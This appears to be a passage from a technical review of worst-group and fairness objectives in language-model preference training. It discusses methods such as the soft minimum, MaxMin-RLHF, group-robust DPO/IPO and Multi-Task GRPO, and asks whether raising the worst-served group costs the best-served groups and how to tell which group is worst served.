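Montero and colleagues, the Apple researchers who proposed the soft minimum, balance quality across the criteria for a good answer instead of across domains or groups of people. They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on 20,000 medical prompts, each with its own list of 5 to 17 criteria. GPT-4o mini judged whether an answer met each criterion. They then standardized the answer's score on each criterion by calculating how many standard deviations it was above or below the average of 16 answers to the same prompt.

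They then combined the scores in several ways. An existing method, GDPO, takes their average. The soft minimum gives more weight to an answer's lowest scores. A third version takes the average and subtracts β times the variance of the scores, just as V-REx penalizes variance across domains.

This is an unusually direct comparison between an objective that can reward leveling down and one that can't. The soft minimum never lowers an answer's reward for improving on a criterion. The explicit penalty, with the β of 1 that the researchers chose, does so whenever the answer's score on that criterion is already more than half a standard deviation above its own average. This would happen often, since the typical spread of scores within an answer under GDPO was about 0.6 standard deviations.

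The researchers repeated each training run with five random seeds and tested the models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health questions with grading criteria. The table gives the average score at each run's best checkpoint and, after the slash, at the end of training.

| Model size | GDPO (average) | Explicit variance penalty | Soft minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.178 / 0.111 | 0.172 / 0.023 | 0.180 / 0.154 |
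| 7 billion | 0.192 / 0.022 | 0.215 / 0.160 | 0.214 / 0.152 |
| 14 billion | 0.207 / 0.042 | 0.222 / 0.153 | 0.254 / 0.217 |

The soft minimum and the explicit penalty did equally well at 7 billion parameters, the size at which the researchers tuned both, using HealthBench itself. With the same settings, the soft minimum did better at the other sizes, though the comparison at 14 billion parameters is less certain because final scores varied a great deal between seeds. At 3 billion parameters, the explicit penalty ended far below even the plain average. So an objective that rewards leveling down can perform well if its strength suits the model, but the soft minimum was less sensitive to the change in size.

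Much of the soft minimum's advantage over GDPO came from avoiding a late collapse. GDPO's 7-billion-parameter models peaked at 0.192 and then lost almost all their gains. Zheng and colleagues saw something similar with PPO, whose returns rose and then declined, while their own method's returns rose and then leveled off. In both cases, evening out the rewards may have helped mainly by stopping the model from pursuing a few easy rewards too far. At 7 billion parameters, the simpler remedy of asking the judge for one overall grade per answer worked about as well, with a final score of 0.160.

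Montero and colleagues also compared the methods on HealthBench's five broad aspects of quality, using one earlier training run of the 7-billion-parameter model for each method. GDPO models tend to communicate well but leave things out, averaging 43.1 percent on communication quality and 12.3 percent on completeness over the five seeds. In the single-run comparison, the soft minimum raised completeness, accuracy and awareness of context, but lowered communication quality and instruction following. In the terms used for groups, this is a trade-off, which a monotone objective permits. However, one run per method is weak evidence for the size of these effects.

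All the criteria in this experiment apply to the same answer, which limits what it implies for users and domains. A person who gets a less polished answer also gets a more complete one, but a mathematician whose assistant has become worse at mathematics and better at law may get nothing in return.

Second, standardizing the scores removes the differences in average level that equalizing is supposed to address. If 15 of 16 answers meet a criterion, the one that fails scores about −3.9. If only one meets it, the 15 that fail each score about −0.26. The soft minimum therefore reacts most strongly to a rare failure on an easy criterion. If a developer likewise standardized scores within each language, a language in which the assistant was always mediocre would look no worse than any other.

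### A trade-off between reasoning tasks

It is easier to see which domains lose when their answers can be checked. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) describes a method that shifts training toward a model's weaker tasks by changing the task weights, without a variance penalty. In an experiment with three tasks, changing the weights alone raised the lowest accuracy from 30.3 to 41.9 percent, while the average fell from 52.0 to 43.9 percent. These figures imply that the average accuracy of the other two tasks fell from about 63 to 45 percent. They lost 18 points each, on average, for a gain of less than 12 points at the bottom.

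Part of the problem was that the weakest task didn't get the full effect of its extra weight. GRPO learns by comparing answers to the same prompt, so it learns nothing from a prompt when all the answers earn the same reward, and the training procedure discarded such prompts. The weakest task lost many prompts this way. The full method adds a sampler that keeps each task's share of the remaining prompts at the intended level. With the sampler, the lowest task accuracy rose to 58.8 percent, above the original average of 52.0 percent, although the best task may still have lost some accuracy.

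## Do worst-group objectives in preference training cost the groups already served well?

Worst-group objectives in preference training sometimes help the worst-served group with almost no loss to the best-served group, and sometimes lower the best-served group's scores by several points. The size of the loss depends on how much the groups' preferences conflict and how strongly training favors the worst-served group. It also depends on the baseline, because preference training usually improves an assistant for most people. A well-served group can therefore end up better off than before training but worse off than if the developer had maximized average reward.

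### A reward model for each group

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) aim to protect minorities whose preferences a single reward model suppresses. They prove that, under certain assumptions, an assistant trained on a single reward model falls short of what would be best for a group by at least a minimum amount, which grows as the group's share of the data shrinks and as its preferences become more unusual.

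Their method needs no demographic labels, only a record of who made which choices. It first sorts people into clusters by *expectation-maximization*, which alternates between two steps:

1. Assign each person to the reward model under which that person's recorded choices are most probable.
2. Refit each reward model on the choices of the people assigned to it.

The developer fixes the number of reward models in advance, and the two steps repeat until the assignments settle. Then, at each step of the assistant's own training, the method computes the average reward the assistant earns from each cluster's reward model and runs a PPO update on the lowest one alone, with the usual KL penalty. This gives the worst-served group all the weight at once, whereas Group DRO shifts weight toward that group gradually. The method also assumes that scores from separately trained reward models are comparable.

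In a first test, GPT-2 wrote movie reviews for simulated users, 80 percent of whom wanted positive reviews of any length and 20 percent of whom wanted short reviews of any tone. Training on a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. The majority had little to lose from shorter reviews because it didn't care about length.

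The larger test used Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, and three datasets that each mixed two groups with different preferences. The table shows how often, in percent, each group's judge preferred the trained model's answer to the original Tulu2-7B's. Group A is the larger group wherever the sizes differ.

| Training | P1, A | P1, B | P2, A | P2, B | P3, A | P3, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
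| Single reward, 10:1 majority | 55.11 | 45.08 | 53.96 | 45.98 | 56.00 | 45.00 |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.00 | 51.97 | 53.73 | 54.00 | 55.85 | 52.62 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.50 | 60.00 | 54.50 | 56.00 | 57.78 | 55.56 |

With a 10:1 majority, training on a single reward made the assistant worse for the minority, who preferred the original model's answers more often than not. On P1, the minority's win rate was 45.08 percent under the single reward and 60.00 percent under MaxMin-RLHF. The majority also did better under MaxMin-RLHF than under that single reward on all three datasets. The researchers also trained single-reward models at ratios of 2:1 and 6:1. Compared with the majority's best single-reward result at any ratio, its result under MaxMin-RLHF was 0.28 points lower on P1 and P3 and 1.05 points lower on P2.

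The jump from 45 to 60 percent overstates what the objective achieved, even though these results look like leveling up. Chakraborty and colleagues describe the data for their method as evenly split between the two groups, so MaxMin-RLHF had far more minority users to learn from than the 10:1 model did. Training a single reward model on equal groups raised the minority to 51.97 percent on P1. Balanced data therefore accounts for about 7 of the 15 points gained on P1, about 8 of the 10 on P2, and about 8 of the 11 on P3.

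The test also used only 50 prompts. If each counts as one independent comparison, a win rate near 50 percent has a standard error of about 7 points, so the experiment can't distinguish a majority that lost nothing from one that lost 5 points. The minority's gain over the 10:1 model is more credible because it appeared on all three datasets, but its lead of 2 or 3 points over the balanced model on P2 and P3 could easily be due to chance.

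GPT-4 simulated all the annotators from written descriptions of each group's preferences, and it also judged the results. Annotators simulated this way are easy to tell apart, and the algorithm had sorted every one of them correctly after four rounds. Real people disagree within groups and sometimes contradict themselves, so the clusters would be less distinct. GPT-4 may also have interpreted the preferences the same way when judging as when simulating the annotators, which would make the trained models look better than they would to real users.

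### Survey answers from five countries

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the worst-group idea to DPO and related methods. For a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, these methods calculate how much training has shifted the model toward the preferred one:

h = ln[π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)] − ln[π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x)].

DPO's loss, −ln σ(βh), keeps falling as the margin h grows. Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses (h − 1/(2β))², which is smallest at a fixed margin, so the model is less likely to become overconfident about a preference that appears only once in the data. Group-robust preference optimization averages either loss within each group and minimizes the largest average, using a multiplicative weight update like group DRO's.

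Unlike MaxMin-RLHF, this method needs to know each person's group, which it adds to the prompt. The model can then give different groups different answers to the same question, which removes much of the conflict between them. If a well-served group still ends up worse off, the likely causes are the model's limited capacity and the division of training effort among groups.

The test with real opinions used Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, and multiple-choice survey questions on subjects such as politics and religion. The researchers prompted the model for the opinion of people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China or Japan. They treated the most popular answer in that country as preferred and another answer, chosen at random, as rejected. They compared ordinary IPO with the robust version over five random seeds.

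The robust version had a lower worst-group loss and a higher worst-group accuracy, and the gap in loss between Group 1, the best-served country, and Group 5, the worst-served, shrank. But the paper plots the results for each country without giving numbers, and its text doesn't report whether Group 1's loss rose. Training moved weight from Groups 1, 3 and 4 to Groups 2 and 5, so any decline in quality was probably in Groups 1, 3 and 4. It would be hard to measure precisely, because only a tenth of the data was held out for testing, including about 31 questions for China and 71 for Japan.

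If the group numbers follow the order in which the paper lists the countries, Groups 2 and 5 are Egypt and Japan. Japan supplied the most data of the five, so a shortage of data wouldn't explain why it was badly served. The model was already worse on both groups at the start of this stage, which Ramesh and colleagues attribute to the underlying language model.

They warn that minimizing the worst group's loss may be too conservative and lead to bad average performance. As an alternative, they propose minimizing

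(1 − χ) · average loss + χ · worst-group loss,

where χ is between 0 and 1. For two equal groups, this is the same as adding χ times the standard deviation to the average loss, so it never rewards leveling down. It also sets a limit on the trade-off: a gain for B can offset a loss to A of up to (1 + χ)/(1 − χ) times its size. At χ = 0.5, the multiple is 3. In the running example, the objective prefers M4, which takes 0.30 from A to give B 0.05, to M0 only if χ exceeds about 0.71. Ramesh and colleagues leave the choice of χ to future work.

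In two of the nine settings they simulated with two artificial groups, the robust version of IPO achieved a lower worst-group loss than ordinary IPO, but the actions it chose were further from the best available for the group with the largest error. The researchers attribute this to overfitting. Reducing the worst-group loss could therefore make a well-served group worse off without giving the worst-served group better answers.

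### Helpful, harmless and humorous

Neither 2024 paper settles whether the best-served groups lost, and the models in both are small and old by today's standards. A later paper, *MPO* (2025), shows larger losses, but it compares three qualities of an answer instead of groups of people. Wang, Gui and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B to be helpful, harmless or humorous, then looked for a single model that did well on all three.

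Their method, Mixing Preference Optimization (MPO), avoids another round of reinforcement learning. It multiplies the specialized models' probabilities for an answer, after raising each to a power:

π(y|x) ∝ π₁(y|x)^w₁ · π₂(y|x)^w₂ · π₃(y|x)^w₃.

The weights add up to 1. An answer is likely under the mixture only if no model with a substantial weight gives it a very low probability. Wang, Gui and colleagues put the rewards on a common scale, then prove that the model that maximizes the lowest of the three objectives is such a mixture, so the developer only has to find three weights.

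They compared MPO with MaxMin-RLHF and with Reward Soups, which averages the specialized models' parameters with equal weights. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged the answers, and the table gives percentage win rates against the original model. β is the strength of the KL penalty used to train the specialized models.

| Method | β | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Soups | 0.1 | 44.8 | 59.4 | 56.4 |
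| MaxMin-RLHF | 0.1 | 44.6 | 56.1 | 51.4 |
| MPO | 0.1 | 46.3 | 53.1 | 54.1 |
| Reward Soups | 0.5 | 51.9 | 53.7 | 50.0 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 0.5 | 46.1 | 53.8 | 54.8 |
| MPO | 0.5 | 54.9 | 53.1 | 57.1 |

At β = 0.1, MPO raised the lowest score, for helpfulness, by 1.5 points over equal averaging, but lowered the highest, for harmlessness, by 6.3 points and humor by 2.3. The helpfulness score was still below 50 percent, so the model was less helpful than before training. MaxMin-RLHF did worse than equal averaging on every objective, including the lowest-scoring one, which it was supposed to improve.

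The losses mostly disappeared for MPO at β = 0.5. It beat equal averaging by 3.0 points on helpfulness and 7.1 on humor, and trailed by 0.6 on harmlessness. The same objective can therefore produce a steep trade-off or come close to leveling up, depending on β, a setting that has nothing to do with fairness.

MaxMin-RLHF may have performed poorly because of its reward models rather than its worst-group objective. It relied on three public reward models, while the other methods combined models that the researchers had trained directly on preferences. Still, these results are a reason to doubt that an objective designed to raise the minimum will do so in practice.

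### Multi-Task GRPO

The most informative recent evidence comes from reasoning tasks whose answers a program can check. This is reinforcement learning on correct answers, not strictly preference training, but it also has to divide one model's training among competing demands. *Multi-Task GRPO* starts by requiring that the rewards on any two tasks differ by at most ε. In the standard mathematical treatment of such a parity constraint, the strongest task can receive a negative weight.

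The paper allows only weights of zero or more. With K tasks, where J_k is the reward on task k and J_min is the lowest, the objective then simplifies to

(1/K) · Σ min(J_k, J_min + ε).

Each task earns credit only up to ε above the weakest task. Leveling down never raises the objective's score, but it can leave the score unchanged. With ε = 0.20 and the two groups of the running example in place of tasks, M0 and M1 both score 0.50.

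Setting ε to zero leaves only the worst task's reward. When the researchers tried this, the weights collapsed onto one task at a time, and the strongest task received almost no training after the early steps. Their algorithm therefore gives each task a score of

I_k + λ · J_k,

where I_k is the task's improvement in the latest step and λ sets how much the level of reward matters. (This λ has no connection to the strength of a variance penalty.) Tasks with below-average scores gain weight. A task can thus gain weight because it is weak or because it has stopped improving. If a strong task starts to deteriorate, its score falls and it gets some weight back, which gives it a protection that a pure worst-group objective lacks until it becomes the worst.

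The improvement term uses GRPO's objective, but the performance level has to come from the actual rewards, because GRPO's objective can be zero both when every answer to a prompt is right and when every answer is wrong. A developer who used it to rank tasks could mistake the worst task for the best.

Discarding uninformative prompts, those whose answers all earn equal reward, also distorts the weights. In a run without the method's sampler, the algorithm gave ARC's abstract pattern puzzles about 80 percent of the weight, but they made up only about 45 percent of the usable batch. The sampler sets a target number of usable prompts for each task and draws replacements until it reaches the target or runs out of attempts. It also draws extra prompts in advance from tasks that lose many of them.

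The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on ARC, Zebra logic puzzles, and Countdown, which asks for a calculation that reaches a target number. They compared their method with ordinary GRPO and with DAPO, a version of GRPO that discards uninformative prompts but doesn't keep the tasks in proportion. The table shows accuracy in percent after 80 hours of training, with the last column calculated from the other two.

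| Method | Worst task | Average of all three | Average of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 34.5 | 53.7 | 63.3 |
| DAPO | 43.2 | 59.4 | 67.5 |
| Multi-Task GRPO, λ = 0.2 | 53.6 | 60.6 | 64.1 |

Compared with DAPO, the new method raised the worst task's score by 10.4 points and the average by 1.2, but the other two tasks fell by an average of 3.4 points, so at least one of them lost at least that much. Compared with ordinary GRPO, it raised the worst task's score by 19.1 points and the other two averaged slightly higher, so neither may have lost anything.

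The paper plots accuracy on Countdown, the best task, but doesn't give the number. It reports that the older methods kept favoring Countdown and gained only marginally on it as a result, which suggests that the best task lost little accuracy. The appendix describes a simpler version that ignores improvement and pulls the weights toward equality. That version reached a similar worst-task accuracy with a higher average, mainly because it did better on Countdown, although it did worse on ARC. Some of Countdown's loss was therefore not needed to raise the worst-task accuracy, though it was needed to help ARC.

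The sampler helped even without any preference for weak tasks. After 720 training steps, the sampler with equal weights reached 54.6 percent accuracy on the worst task and 68.9 percent on average, compared with 52.6 and 65.2 percent for DAPO. Adding the adaptive weights, with λ = 0.25, raised worst-task accuracy to 58.8 percent. The overall average would have had to reach 70.3 percent for the other two tasks to lose no accuracy on average, but the paper describes the overall average only as competitive.

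The loss for the best-served domains was clearer when the researchers trained on easy, medium and hard versions of all three tasks. With λ = 1.2, the lowest accuracy among the nine versions was 46.3 percent, about 6 points above DAPO's, but average accuracy fell as λ increased. With λ at 0.1 or 0.3, the hard tasks improved relative to DAPO, while the easy ones, which the model already handles well, got worse.

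The pattern was similar in a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, trained on competition mathematics, ARC, chemistry and physics. ARC was the weakest of the four, and accuracy on it was 15.0 percent with GRPO, 25.0 with DAPO, 33.1 with λ = 0.05 and 37.6 with λ = 0.2. The average was again lower with the higher λ.

Each of these losses is an improvement that another training method would have delivered, not a decline from the model's original performance on a task. The difference doesn't matter to a developer choosing between methods, since users get the lower quality either way, but it does matter to users comparing the new assistant with the one they had last month.

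### What the worst score and the average leave out

Researchers who test worst-group objectives often summarize the results with two numbers, the lowest score and the average. With two equally weighted groups, these are enough to work out the other group's score. With three groups, they determine only the sum of the other two. Suppose retraining changes an assistant's quality as follows:

| Model | Group A | Group B | Group C | Worst | Average |
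|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| After | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.62 |

The average and the minimum both improve, but A loses 0.18. With more groups, these two numbers are even less informative about the best-served group. If ten groups have an average of 0.60 and a minimum of 0.40, the best-served group's quality could be anywhere from 0.62 to 1.00.

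If the average of all the groups except the worst falls, as it did between DAPO and Multi-Task GRPO, at least one of those groups must be worse off. But if that average rises, the best-served group may still have lost while those in the middle gained. A paper that reports only the worst group's score and the average therefore usually can't show that its method harmed nobody.

*APPA* (2026) describes a method for training on preferences from several groups without pooling their data. It scores how well the model matches each group's answers and reports the mean and minimum of those scores. For their simulations, Ramesh and colleagues report only the largest loss and the largest error, and no average. The minimum is a natural way to check whether such a method achieved its goal, but it doesn't show whether the groups already served well became worse off.

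*Multi-Task GRPO* also reports the average percentage change from DAPO across tasks, a measure the paper acknowledges emphasizes improvements on low-performing tasks. If accuracy falls from 90 to 81 percent on one task and rises from 10 to 12 percent on another, the average relative change is +5 percent, even though average accuracy drops from 50 to 46.5 percent. For one model, the paper also compares each method at the training step where its worst-task accuracy was highest, so losses on other tasks don't affect which step is chosen.

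Averages can also hide losses for the worst-served group. When Chakraborty and colleagues changed the data from equal groups to a 10:1 majority, their single reward model's accuracy fell from 70.4 to 42.0 percent for the minority and rose from 66.8 to 71.6 percent for the majority. Average accuracy weighted by the number of users hardly changed, from 68.6 to 68.9 percent, but the average that weights the two groups equally fell from 68.6 to 56.8 percent.

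A table of every group's score avoids these problems if it includes the original model, an ordinarily trained one and the new one. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) shows what such reporting can reveal, though it did not test a worst-group objective. Starting from four base models, the researchers used DPO to train a separate version for each group, then checked how often each version chose its group's most common answer to new questions.

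Every group improved, but the gap between the best- and worst-served groups widened, whether the researchers divided people by politics, gender or another characteristic. Democrats started ahead and gained more, so the political gap roughly doubled. Men started ahead of women, but women gained about three times as much and overtook them. The worst-served group's score and the average would have shown the improvement but not this reversal.

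## Can we tell which group is worst served?

Preference data alone can't show which group an assistant serves worst. They measure how much better one answer is than another for the same group, but not how good either answer is. A developer therefore needs other evidence, such as test scores or ratings, which have their own distortions. Which group counts as worst served also depends on whether the term means having the lowest quality or falling furthest short of what was possible, and on how the developer defines the groups.

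### What preferences leave open

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) shows that Bradley–Terry training can recover the true rewards up to an additive constant. The constant is arbitrary because training uses only differences in reward. It is harmless within one group, but MaxMin-RLHF compares average rewards from separate reward models, so the constants can determine which group it treats as worst served.

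Suppose a developer is choosing between two assistants, X and Y, and has a reward model for each of two equally large groups.

| B's rewards | X (A, B) | Y (A, B) | Higher average | Higher minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As fitted | 1.0, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.8 | X | Y |
| With 1 added | 1.0, 1.6 | 0.7, 1.8 | X | X |
| Doubled | 1.0, 1.2 | 0.7, 1.6 | Y | X |

If we add 1 to all of B's rewards, they fit B's choices exactly as well as before. Both assistants' averages rise by the same amount, so X still has the higher average. But the worst-served group under X changes from B to A, and X replaces Y as the better choice under the worst-group objective.

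The scale of the rewards is uncertain too. Sun and colleagues write the probability of a choice as σ((μ₁ − μ₂)/b), where b measures the random variation in choices, and point out that the fitted rewards can absorb b. If the true difference between two answers is 2 and b is 1, people choose the better answer 88 percent of the time, and the fitted difference is 2. If b is 2, they choose it 73 percent of the time, and the fitted difference is only 1. Noisier choices therefore shrink the differences between a group's fitted rewards. If B's judges are twice as noisy as A's, the developer should double B's fitted rewards before comparing them with A's. In the table, doubling them changes even the choice based on averages.

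A 73 percent majority can also come from a group whose members disagree but are each certain. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that in such a group, with unlimited comparisons and a flexible enough model, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by how often a random judge prefers them to a random alternative, which voting theorists call the Borda count. An answer that everyone finds acceptable can therefore outrank one that most people love, and a group's reward needn't track the welfare of any particular member.

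Developers can collect evidence of how strongly people prefer an answer. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses response times, since people tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger. But some people are generally faster than others, so the method compares times only within similar sets of choices, such as those of one person. It can therefore improve estimates of what each person cares about most, but it doesn't show whether one person cares more than another.

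### Comparing welfare between people

Economists have faced this problem since at least the 1930s, when Lionel Robbins argued that observing people's choices gives no scientific way to compare one person's satisfaction with another's. Social choice theorists later worked out which comparisons different rules require. Maximizing total welfare requires comparing gains and losses between people but not their levels of welfare, while maximin requires comparing levels to identify who is worst off. This is why the added constant in the table affected only the minimum.

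Some methods compare groups by assumption rather than measurement. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) proves welfare guarantees for many groups at once by assuming that everyone's utility lies between 0 and 1 and that everyone's choices are equally noisy. These assumptions are reasonable if everyone should count equally, but they leave no way to distinguish a person who is nearly indifferent between all answers from one who has strong feelings but chooses carelessly.

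The scale can also give people undue influence. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that when RLHF pools everyone's preferences, a participant can generally gain by exaggerating the scale of their own, and that a larger exaggeration always works better. Under a worst-group objective, members of a group would instead have an incentive to report that the assistant serves them badly.

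### Ratings and model judges

Asking people to rate answers directly provides some of the missing information. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) trained reward models on human ratings of helpfulness from 0 to 4. One version learned each prompt's average rating as well as the differences between its answers, and another learned only the differences. Each model then picked the 30 percent of answers it scored highest across 1,123 new prompts. At the larger of two model sizes, the version that learned the averages picked answers rated 0.12 points higher. However, it was slightly less accurate at ranking answers to the same prompt, at 75.3 percent compared with 76.1.

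Even reward models trained only on comparisons seem to learn something about how average scores should differ between prompts. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted each prompt's average score, the selected answers became less helpful for all six of the main reward models they tested, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Three of those models were trained on pairwise preferences, which don't determine the average. A network that has seen many prompts probably generalizes from one to another, so its averages aren't arbitrary in practice.

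Those levels can still be badly wrong for a group. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave eight automatic evaluators the same questions and answers in 23 languages, using professional translations. Prompted language models gave the highest-scoring languages, such as Hindi and Hebrew, 0.4 to 0.5 points more on a five-point scale than the lowest-scoring ones, such as Italian and French. Reward models also gave higher scores to languages with less training data, and English had the lowest average score. An assistant whose Hindi answers were half a point worse than its English ones might therefore get equal scores for both, and a worst-group objective could direct more training to English.

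The usual test of a reward model measures how often it scores the better of two answers higher, which doesn't reveal this bias. One model ranked pairs correctly 93 percent of the time in English and 87 percent in Ukrainian. But with the same minimum score for both languages, 23 percent of English answers passed, compared with 67 percent of Ukrainian answers.

Human ratings have a similar weakness. *PEBS* (2026) notes that some people use a narrow range of a 100-point scale, some use a wide range and some start from a different baseline. If these habits vary by culture, a group may appear badly served because its members rarely give high marks.

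### Mathematics and writing

A developer who compares domains doesn't have to compare people's satisfaction, but still needs a common scale. In mathematics, a program can count how many problems the assistant solves. In writing, another model usually grades the answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes a baseline that converts a judge's rating from 1 to 10 into a reward between 0 and 1. If 1 becomes 0 and 10 becomes 1, an average rating of 7.3 becomes 0.70. If the assistant also solves 70 percent of mathematics problems, the two domains look equally well served. But if a more lenient judge gives the same written answers an average of 9.1, writing rises to 0.90 and mathematics looks like the worse-served domain, although the assistant hasn't changed.

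AI judges can differ widely in how they use the same scoring scale. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two GPT-OSS judges used the whole range from 1 to 10 when scoring mathematical solutions, while two Qwen judges gave mostly scores near 10. Rewording the instructions to the GPT-OSS judges also changed how they used the scale but had little effect on how they ranked the solutions, so, as with preferences, the rankings were more reliable than the scores.

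A pass rate has a clearer meaning than a judge's score, but it depends on which problems the developer chose. Replacing school problems with olympiad problems could make mathematics the weakest domain without any change in the assistant. The checkable anchors that Wang, Yao and colleagues used can correct a judge only when a request also has a checkable form, which a request for a short story does not.

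### Absolute quality, gain and regret

Suppose the developer has solved these problems and can measure quality accurately on a common scale. Quality for Group A was 0.55 before training and is now 0.70, and the best any available model could give it is 0.90. Quality for Group B was 0.45 and is now 0.50, and the best any available model could give it is 0.55.

| Yardstick | A | B | Worse served |
|---|---|---|---|
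| Absolute quality | 0.70 | 0.50 | B |
| Gain over the starting model | 0.15 | 0.05 | B |
| Regret (shortfall from the best possible) | 0.20 | 0.05 | A |
| Share of the possible gain achieved | 43% | 50% | A |

Maximin would help B, because B's quality of 0.50 is the lowest. Minimizing the largest regret would help A, even though A is already better off, because B is close to its limit. When researchers measure loss instead of quality, they also call regret *excess loss* or *excess risk*.

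Gain and regret have an advantage for preference data because both are differences within a group, so the unknown constant cancels. The unknown scale remains, so if B's judges are noisy, B's regret looks smaller than it is. Dividing a group's gain by its largest possible gain removes the scale too, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution from bargaining theory equalizes this share. But a group that could gain only 0.01 and gained nothing would then look worse served than a group that gained 0.20 out of a possible 0.50.

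A group's gain also depends on its quality before training. A group whose quality rose from 0.95 to 0.96 has gained little, but it is well served. A developer who tries to raise the smallest gain accepts the starting model's inequalities and may direct training to the group that needs it least.

In *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, Agarwal and Zhang (2022) argue for regret with a small example. A model must use a single estimate to predict a number in two domains, and its loss is the squared error. In one domain the number is always 0.1. In the other it is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so even the ideal estimate of 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.25. The developer can choose only 0.3 or 0.6 as the estimate.

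| Estimate | Loss in the steady domain | Loss in the noisy domain | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Minimizing the largest loss selects 0.6, which improves the noisy domain by 0.03 and makes the steady one worse by 0.21. Minimizing the largest regret selects 0.3.

They also give an example in which minimizing the largest regret leads to the worse choice. One model has losses of 0.50 and 0.90 in two domains, and another has losses just above 0.50 and 0.40. The lowest achievable losses are 0 and 0.40, so the first model's largest regret is 0.50 and the second's is slightly higher. Minimax regret therefore selects the first model, which avoids a tiny increase in loss in the first domain but gives up an improvement of 0.50 in the second. This happens because the lowest achievable loss in the first domain comes from a third model that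 is perfect there but so bad in the second domain that no one would choose it.

Other research also suggests that neither yardstick is always better. *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression* (Nietert and Kuhn, 2026) proves that minimizing the worst-case loss keeps regret nearly as low as possible in some regression problems but not in others. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) compares RLHF methods, with a stronger reward model as the standard of true quality. Training against the largest regret reached a peak score of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for ordinary GRPO and 0.79 for training against the worst-case reward. The worst case in that study is taken over possible errors in the reward model, though, not over groups of users.

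To use regret for groups, a developer has to estimate the best quality each group could have, for example by training a separate model for each one. The estimate depends on how much data and effort go into that model. If the best available Yorùbá model reaches only 0.55 because few people have collected Yorùbá text, an assistant with a quality of 0.50 has a regret of 0.05, which makes a neglected group look well served. Under maximin, the developer would still prioritize that group, which may be useful if it can collect more data and wasteful if it can only retrain on the data it has.

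### Effort that can't help

An error is irreducible if no available model can avoid it. In the earlier example of a model with a single weight w, mistakes in B's test answers pushed the worst-group solution to w = 1, where A's loss is 0.68 and B's is 0.70. The regrets, which exclude irreducible error, are 0.5w² for A and 0.5(1 − w)² for B, however many mistakes B's test contains. Minimizing the larger regret therefore gives w = 0.5. A's loss is then 0.305, which is 0.375 lower than in the worst-group solution, and B's is 0.825, which is 0.125 higher.

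Disagreement has a similar effect when the objective uses the loss on people's choices, as the DPO version of group-robust preference optimization does. If members of a group split 95 to 5 on every pair of answers, the lowest possible average loss is about 0.20, compared with about 0.50 if they split 80 to 20. Even if a model predicted both groups' choices as well as possible, the more divided group would still have the higher loss and count as worst served, and giving it more weight couldn't lower that loss.

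Montero and colleagues tested how much weight an unreliable signal receives. In the 3-billion-parameter version of their medical experiment, they corrupted the judge's verdicts on one weak criterion. At the highest level of corruption, they flipped each verdict with a probability of one half, so the verdicts contained no information. Under the soft minimum, the criterion's weight rose from 1.01 times an equal share without corruption to 1.19 times. Under the hard minimum, which counts only the lowest score, it rose from 0.92 to 2.10 times an equal share. With ten criteria, that would be about 21 percent of the total weight.

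Neither method can detect an unreliable criterion, but the soft minimum limits the damage by keeping some weight on the other criteria. In this test, scores on HealthBench changed by at most 0.008, so there was no detectable damage. The test may understate the risk for groups of people, because it used standardized scores, which prevent a criterion from gaining weight just because its average is always low, and group DRO has no such protection.

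### Where the groups begin and end

Suppose a developer measures a quality of 0.80 for group A and 0.40 for group B, as in M0. A's average could hide a minority served worse than B. If 90 percent of A's members get 0.85 and the other 10 percent get 0.35, the average is still 0.80. If A makes up 90 percent of all users, this minority is 9 percent of users, nearly as many as B. A worst-group objective would direct training toward B and might make the minority even worse off. If the developer measured this minority separately, it would be the worst-served group.

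Dividing people by one characteristic at a time can hide even larger differences. Suppose younger English speakers and older Hindi speakers get 0.90, while older English speakers and younger Hindi speakers get 0.50. If the four groups are the same size, both languages and both age groups average 0.70, so comparing by language or by age shows no gap even though half the users get 0.50. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes research on this problem by Michael Kearns and colleagues, who named it *fairness gerrymandering*, and reports that common fairness methods often leave large gaps at such intersections. For example, the retail agent that Seshadri and colleagues tested served Black speakers of African American Vernacular English who were over 55 worse than it served Black speakers of that dialect as a whole.

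A group's regret can also be zero when the users in it could be better served separately. Brodkey and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user and two answers, each worth 1 to a different type and 0 to the other. If the developer treats everyone as one group, any fixed mixture of the two answers averages 0.5, so the group's regret is zero. If the developer separates the types and both get an even mixture, each type has a regret of 0.5.

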